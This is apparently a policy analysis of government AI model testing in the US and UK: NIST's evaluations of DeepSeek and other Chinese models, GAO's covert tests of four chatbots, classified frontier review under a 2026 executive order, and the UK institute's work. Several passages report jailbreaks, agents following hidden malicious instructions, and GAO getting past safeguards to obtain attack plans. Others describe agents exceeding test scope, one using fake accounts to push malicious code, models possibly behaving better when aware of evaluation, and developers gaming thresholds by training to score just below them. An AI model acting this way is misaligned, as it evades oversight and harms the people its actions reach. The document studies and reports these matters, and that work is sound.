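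Rotating team leads limits the familiarity that builds up over years of working with one company. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to step down after five years. A new lead on an AI testing team would need time to learn the developer's systems, but a deputy who stays can pass on most of that knowledge. For the same reason, if a government team has helped a developer design its safeguards, another team should test them.

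These rules don't change how people think. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing evaluators and laboratory staff as sharing social networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Hiring nurses, chemists or benefits officers for part of the work would probably do more to reduce this overlap than stricter rules on owning shares.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This could give testers far better access, but it could also make them feel like coworkers. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already arisen.

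### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The US centre's first big public report on a Chinese developer shows how a technically useful test can lose credibility because of how it is framed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The centre used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

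The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

The gaps were much larger in the security results. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean rates of 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

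NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the growth started from a low base.

The announcement also quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who said that American AI "dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the report itself, according to MeriTalk, said that including a model was not a claim that it was superior to any other, and that the report's measurements had known methodological limitations. Someone who read only the announcement would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than the testers did.

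In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his criticisms deserve an answer.

Hartford's main complaint is that the report blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, and the downloadable weights, which anyone can run without sending any data. The difference is real, and Lutnick ignored it in his statement. But a jailbreak weakness is part of the model and remains when someone runs it elsewhere. So does the censorship, which also appeared in weights run locally, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Hartford is right that the evaluation provided no evidence of spyware or backdoors, though NIST doesn't allege any in its list of findings.

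Hartford also says, wrongly, that NIST compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the American reference models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. A stronger objection is that the 8% figure combines all the American reference models. Customers usually reach the closed ones through a company's servers, which may add filters that downloaded weights lack, so part of the gap could come from the service rather than the model. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would have been fairer, and one that also included Llama and Mistral would have shown whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. In NIST's favor, it used DeepSeek's most secure model for these tests.

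Hartford has a stronger point about political bias. NIST looked for Chinese government narratives but not American ones. That is a reasonable choice for an American security agency, but the results can't show which country's models are more biased overall. A test that used misleading claims from several governments would have been more convincing abroad.

He also objects that nobody outside NIST can reproduce the results on its private benchmarks. Keeping a test private does protect against contamination, but NIST could have let a second tester run the benchmarks.

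| Condition | How the evaluation fares |
|---|---|
| Independence from the developer | Strong: DeepSeek's weights were public, so the centre didn't need its permission |
| Independence from politicians | Weak: the AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and a cabinet member promoted the results |
| Disclosed methods | Fairly good: the report described its benchmarks, but some of the questions are private |
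| Plan recorded in advance | NIST's announcement mentions none |
| Equal treatment | Weak: the American models were in the test as yardsticks, and their developers faced no critical report of their own |
| Developer's chance to reply | NIST's announcement mentions none |
| Repetition | Possible for the public benchmarks, because anyone can download the weights |
| Rules on staff conflicts | NIST's announcement mentions none |

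The large security gaps are probably real, since prompts or chance would not normally explain a difference as large as 94% versus 8%. The cost finding is weaker because it concerns one chosen American model at one point in time. Neither result supports Lutnick's claim about foreign AI in general, because the centre tested models from only one foreign company.

Advocates use these findings in policy arguments. An article in Just Security that argues for restrictions on Chinese AI relies on the centre's report that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. The article concedes that users can inspect open weights and run them on American hardware. Government testers need to choose which models to test without political direction, especially when the results affect trade.

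### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's methods had improved by the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the centre says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and didn't select them by their results. It also checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a good substitute for asking the developer.

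By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. The centre's tests, two of which used held-out material, put it about eight months behind. On the centre's combined scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times as high. But the gap varied a lot by type of task. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but was well behind it on cyber tasks and on moving software between programming languages.

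This time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing this helped the centre's credibility more than a disclaimer would have, because it was not the result the commerce secretary would have wanted.

Other reports gave Chinese developers credit. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from China at its release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. According to NIST, the centre finished that assessment 22 days after the release, and the full report compared the model with earlier frontier models from China and the United States. In 2025, Hartford had criticised the lack of older American models. Kimi K3 later scored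 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, and overtook GLM-5.2, NIST reported.

Unequal treatment of Chinese and American models remained the weak point in the centre's credibility. Every evaluation in NIST's list of posts, from the centre's renaming in 2025 up to the evaluation of GLM-5.3, is of a Chinese model. The centre also tested American models, but under confidential agreements, and it stopped publishing evaluation reports altogether in 2026. A sceptical reader abroad could reasonably ask what its tests of American models had found.

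### GAO's covert tests of American chatbots

GAO, which answers to Congress, published the kind of result that was missing from the centre's list. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and all four produced feasible plans for attacks. Two gave information on building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information on attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

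GAO needed no agreement with the companies, so none of them could limit the test or stop publication. It chose the four most used platforms from usage statistics, then randomly assigned each to a scenario and to a letter from A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The public summary doesn't show which platform each letter stands for. This treats the companies evenly and prevents readers from ranking the platforms, which the results couldn't support because each platform faced only one scenario.

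The tests show that determined users could get past the safeguards of all four products, but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. GAO also says the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. Testing that claim of uplift properly would require a comparison group working without AI. GAO instead checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is good evidence that the plans were feasible but weaker evidence of how much time the chatbots saved.

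GAO is a useful check on the US centre because the executive branch, which promotes American AI companies abroad, had no control over whether GAO's report appeared. However, GAO has less expertise than the centre, and it tests products that are already public, which is too late to influence their release. It isn't free of politics either. It took up the subject because it was asked to, and when the report became public on 18 November, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) prominently featured a warning from Senator Maggie Hassan.

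GAO could also help when a government keeps its evidence secret. An agency can tell the public, without revealing any test questions, whether its classified results make a model look more dangerous than its published results do. GAO staff with security clearances could then read the full record and report publicly on whether that summary was fair.

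## How US frontier testing became classified in 2026

Until June 2026 the US centre led the government's testing of frontier models, mostly with unclassified tests, and could publish its findings. Executive Order 14409 then gave the main decision about models with strong hacking abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By early August the administration had also told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments, forced two models off the market for 19 days, and finished review rules that it would not release.

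### What Section 3 of the order sets up

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a review process for new models.

The process begins with classified benchmarking of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop the benchmarking in consultation with White House officials and NIST. Section 3 covers no other danger, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

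The NSA's director then determines what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The wording leaves the extent of this power somewhat unclear. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets it as letting the director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it. Senator Ted Budd, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), thinks the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

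Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are selected organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order doesn't limit how long this stage lasts, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. News reports often leave this stage out and describe the 30 days as coming before public release. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

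The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order states the aim, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these, its power to control exports, ten days later.

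The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the design. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If agencies store sensitive details about many models in federal systems, those systems become a target for spies.

### The halt to the US centre's reports

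On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the US centre to pause publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly one of the officials behind the instruction. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

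The centre's position had been weakening for some weeks. In May the Commerce Department removed the web page about its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In his letter, which his office released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he also praised the NSA's expertise and argued that the two bodies should work together. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), he complained that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

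Despite the halt, NIST has posted assessments of three Chinese models since June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), and the centre has continued to issue guidance on methods. None of the assessments covers an American model, but neither did any published in the year before the halt, so the instruction changed what readers see less than the headlines suggested. Its larger effect may have been to prevent reports on American models just as they were becoming dangerous enough for the government to restrict.

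### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the week of the Journal's story, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Claude Mythos 5 for the general public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using both models. Anthropic paused access for every user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which was presumably too little time to sort its customers by nationality.

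The department first let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

The legal basis for the controls was weak. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But customers of a hosted model receive its answers, not the model itself. The rules fit this case awkwardly, according to an analysis in Harvard Law Review. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. No court tested the argument before the department lifted the controls.

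The government's action against Mythos may still have been legitimate. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes how the administration has used its power, accepts that possibility. But the government has published no test result that would let anyone check. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so outsiders would want to know how much its concerns influenced the decision to act and whether government testers had confirmed them.

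OpenAI's next model went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but a competitor had just lost its best products without publicly refusing anything. The Center for American Progress concludes that the system is "voluntary" in name only. That seems roughly right for the largest American developers, though two cases in one month are limited evidence.

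### The framework that the White House would not publish

An official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

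The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed it at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those who attended agreed to the arrangement, and describes complaints from smaller developers who had not seen it. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release. According to The Next Web, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else to work without knowing the rules.

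Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, and the legal authority for it, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government's first response, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

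On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| A draft of the executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
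| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

Despite the refusal, the index shows that the messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the government finished the framework, and a day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials were therefore already deciding who could have new models while still writing the rules.

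The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the framework despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. One of the government's grounds is an exemption that covers only properly classified information, but in August an official had called the document unclassified. Either the government classified it afterwards or the official was wrong, and a judge may have to decide whether the classification is justified. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

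### The NSA's growing role

The NSA's role in this work also comes from a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days after signing the order. The memorandum told the NSA, through its AI Security Center, and other agencies to work with industry on protecting advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service notes could include joint testing. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. That goes well beyond the order, which provides for government access only to covered models, and only if developers agree.

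The president has also chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton now has a leading role in AI policy and also oversees the NSA, the intelligence agency that decides which models the policy covers. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of 6 December, VandeHei (2026) thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice.

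VandeHei's report is mainly about encryption. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research.

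According to the same report, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he views the government's handling of the encryption problem favourably.

The claim about rejected models is hard to assess because VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what "rejected" means. The administration might have refused to clear a model, or it might have asked for a delay and got one. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 could account for much of "several", although the reference to unreleased models suggests there are others. If the NSA did reject a model outright, that seems to conflict with the order's disclaimer, unless the developer agreed to hold the model back.

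Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA could have asked for a pause without contradicting its denial, since a company could stop that research and still release models on schedule.

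### The case for secrecy

Good tests of hacking ability often use real software flaws, so publishing a test can reveal flaws to attackers before defenders have fixed them. Publishing results can also be dangerous. If the government announced that a certain open-weight model could break into a common type of factory controller, criminals would know which model to download and what to attack. The encryption findings are an extreme example, because banks and governments need years to replace the systems that a breakthrough would expose.

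Developers can also game published thresholds. A developer that knew the test and the threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold, avoid the review, and restore the missing ability later with a little extra training. This is a strong reason to hide the test questions but a weaker reason to hide which kinds of ability trigger a review, because a developer can't aim for a score on a test it can't run.

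Few other agencies can match the NSA's skills. It knows the methods of capable foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new. The Energy Department's laboratories and the US centre can also red-team top models, although VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to do so. The centre, however, is probably too small to do this job alone.

Developers may also be more open when they trust the testers to keep information confidential. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Companies would be reluctant to answer if competitors might read the replies. A public list of trusted partners would also show thieves which organisations hold a powerful model before its release.

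### The case against secrecy

Secret tests can give wrong results, and few people can notice when they do. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that would solve 57% of such tasks in the long run has about a 30% chance of reaching 60 by luck. Its developer could ask for a second run, but only if it knew how many tasks there were and how close the score was. The international network's pilot showed that a second team can catch a wrong score, but the order doesn't require a second team.

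The NSA also has a conflict of interest that an outside tester would not have. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so when a model finds a new software flaw during a test, the agency could report it to the software's maker or keep it for its own use.

Classified testing also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. When the administration imposed the export controls, it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, after the company had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. All of Anthropic's customers lost access, while OpenAI got a limited launch and approval within two weeks. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous. But without published criteria or results, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons, and officials who acted for security reasons can't prove it. The Center for American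 Progress describes a hypothetical government that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Nothing public suggests that this has happened.

Developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will need a review. Even at companies that have the rules, few employees may be able to read the classified parts. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* is that most staff at the laboratories have no security clearance. Engineers who don't know which abilities concern the NSA can't build safeguards against them.

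Customers that build services on a model, such as hospitals, banks and universities, learned in June that the government could switch it off in an afternoon. Investors could be affected too. Two of the leading developers were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. A secret decision to hold back a new model could change the value of those shares.

Classified testing keeps useful information from safety researchers. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the July escape of its agents about six weeks later, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that nobody outside the process can find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Foreign testers also lack information. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers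 from sharing models with other governments, which would matter a great deal to the UK institute.

Secrecy about the rules needs a separate justification from secrecy about the tests. The arguments about attackers and gaming the tests support hiding questions, exploits and detailed results, but give little support for hiding how long a review may last or how a developer can appeal.

### Research centres as outside assessors

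In the October 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposed keeping the classified process and adding a check to it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu named four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

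Liu's proposal is based on FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. In FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines the service, and federal officials decide whether to authorise it. Under Liu's proposal, a research centre would assess the AI model, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The cloud company usually hires and pays the assessor in FedRAMP. Liu's proposal would improve on this because the research centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money.

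They would be much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds them. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which makes it a poor choice for catching the NSA's mistakes. A centre with a different sponsor would be better, and the Energy Department's laboratories could do the same work.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time is probably the harder problem. If an assessor took the EU code's minimum of 20 business days and started after the NSA had finished, the review would need a second month. To avoid that delay, the assessor would have to either test in parallel with the NSA or check the NSA's methods once a year and rerun only a sample of its tests. The second option would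 take less work and probably catch most lasting errors, but its findings would often come too late to help the developer of a particular model.

The assessors' work would also be classified, like the NSA's. They could reassure Congress and developers with cleared staff, but the public would have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence, just as with the NSA.

Under the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, an applicant might have to run an electricity grid or maintain software that many hospitals use, and be able to protect a model from theft. Companies could then see why they were turned down. Publishing criteria would cost little, but some applicants would learn to describe themselves in the right terms, so officials would need to check their claims. The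 change would most help smaller organisations, such as the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order elsewhere promises to help, because they are unlikely to have contacts in the White House.

### What the government could publish safely

Export controls offer a useful precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability.

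A plain description of the abilities that matter would be more useful than a threshold based on computing power. Earlier American proposals used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. Computing power is easy to measure but, as De Mooy acknowledges, it is a poor indicator of danger, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing and a small amount of further training can add new skills. A description such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help" would give developers warning without revealing any test questions.

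The table combines De Mooy's suggestions with the limits that the case for secrecy supports.

| Subject | What the government could publish | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The kinds of ability that trigger a review, and the standard of evidence | Test questions, exact scores and the cut-off |
| Timing | When the 30 days start, the grounds for extending them, and what happens when they end | Nothing |
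| Outcome | One of a fixed set of decisions, with the legal basis for any restriction | The technical findings behind it |
| Trusted partners | The criteria, and how many partners there are in each sector | Names that would attract attackers |
| Appeals | Who hears them, and what a developer is told | Evidence that reveals a weakness |
| Yearly figures | How many models the government reviewed, how long it took, and how many it delayed or refused | The names of unreleased models |

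De Mooy would also let a developer release its model by default when the time limit expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This would keep government neglect from delaying a release, but it would also reward a developer that was slow to answer the testers' questions. Pausing the time limit while the government waits for an answer would fix that.

If yearly figures showed that the government had reviewed eight models and delayed one, people in the industry could probably guess which. This is a minor drawback, since a delayed launch is hard to hide anyway. The figures would also show whether VandeHei's "several" means three models or a dozen.

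The government could publish detailed findings later. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw, allow around 90 days for a fix, and then publish. The government could do the same with weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but not with dangerous abilities in open-weight models, because nobody can take back the weights once they are released.

The US centre has already shown that some cyber results are safe to publish. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute gave scores for developing software exploits without revealing an exploit. A similar score for an American model might embarrass its developer, but attackers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn by trying the model once it was on sale.

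## The UK AI Security Institute's record

The UK institute tests many of the same American models as the NSA and the US centre, but it publishes much more about its findings. It can't block a model's release and has no legal right to see a model before release. In September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt the institute's access too.

### Place in government, money and staff

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department took AI growth and infrastructure, and the culture department took cyber security.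 No act of Parliament set up the institute, so ministers could move it by announcement, and a later government could close it the same way.

The institute is now very close to the prime minister. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Findings should reach decision-makers faster, but she now both advises on policy and helps run the body that supplies the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which is harder to show under this arrangement.

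DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26. DSIT's annual report for that year says the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, a figure the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also gave in his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The allocation comes to no more than £660,000 per technical employee, far above a civil service salary, so much of the money probably goes on computing, research grants and other staff.

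The institute pays less than private companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. It relies on the promise of influence to recruit them. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers "direct lines to No. 10" and work with frontier developers.

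The institute's budget may buy less testing than it seems to, because good tests are getting expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in cyber attacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If each attempt at a task uses £100 of computing, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost £100,000 per model. Attempts that run ten times as long would raise that to £1 million, and the institute tests many models a year. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025, could help with open-weight models, but closed models usually run on their developers' servers.

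### Access by agreement, and how it failed

By spring 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT. These agreements are voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could make them mandatory.

The arrangement broke down in September 2026. Anthropic gave its new Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations but not to the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) calls this the institute's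 second blow of the month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped stop the US centre from publishing in June. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is consistent with the institute's earlier access only if previous models reached it after an American review but before release.

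On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models, because news that the company had held back Mythos 5.1 was out by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal.

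On 12 October the government said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It didn't say which models. If they were the September models, the institute was about three weeks too late to influence their launch.

### Work with intelligence, defence and police bodies

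The institute's closest security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The two are working out how the government should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies it usually plans for. The institute also drew on the NCSC's advice when it rebuilt its test environment after the July incident, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Some of the institute's expertise comes from intelligence staff such as Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, who was its interim director in early 2026, according to the wiki entry *AI Security Institute*.

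When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It also announced a partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory. Narayan later told Parliament that the defence investment plan includes £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. This sum is well above the institute's annual budget, but Narayan didn't specify in the statement which body will run either programme.

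The NCSC advises Britain's institute and uses its findings, whereas the NSA decides which models the American review covers. The British public can therefore read about some of the institute's work, though the government says little about what the institute tests for its security partners.

### What the cyber tests found

In its December 2025 trends report, the institute found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also measures cyber ability by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. It estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months.

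By May 2026 the institute's estimate of the growth rate was much higher. According to Narayan, it found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend. A model that can manage a one-hour task today would manage a task of about 2.8 hours in a year at the slower rate, and 5.3 hours at the faster one. The testing may account for part of the change, since the institute's July warning implies that an old test with a small computing budget would have scored some models too low.

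The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 it ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take control. The model finished in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack without help. It is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against a real company, because with only ten attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so a real company with good monitoring would be a harder target.

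In July the institute's agents attacked real targets by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. Ten of all 122 runs had this problem, so the other six models went beyond the scope in one of their 79 runs. The difference between 21% and about 1% is too large to dismiss as chance, even though some of the runs influenced each other.

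On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of what had happened. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If the models behaved better only because they recognised the test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

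### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

The trends report's broadest claim about biology and chemistry was that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and are "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" that was previously out of their reach (quoted in *AI Security Institute*). The claim about knowledge is well supported, but the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues makes the claim about lab work less certain.

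The institute's most striking figure is easy to misread: 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of people succeed with only the internet, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 34%, or 3.4 times as many people. If 40% succeed with only the internet, the rate rises to about 76%, which is less than double. Security officials need both success rates, as well as the ratio, to judge how worried to be.

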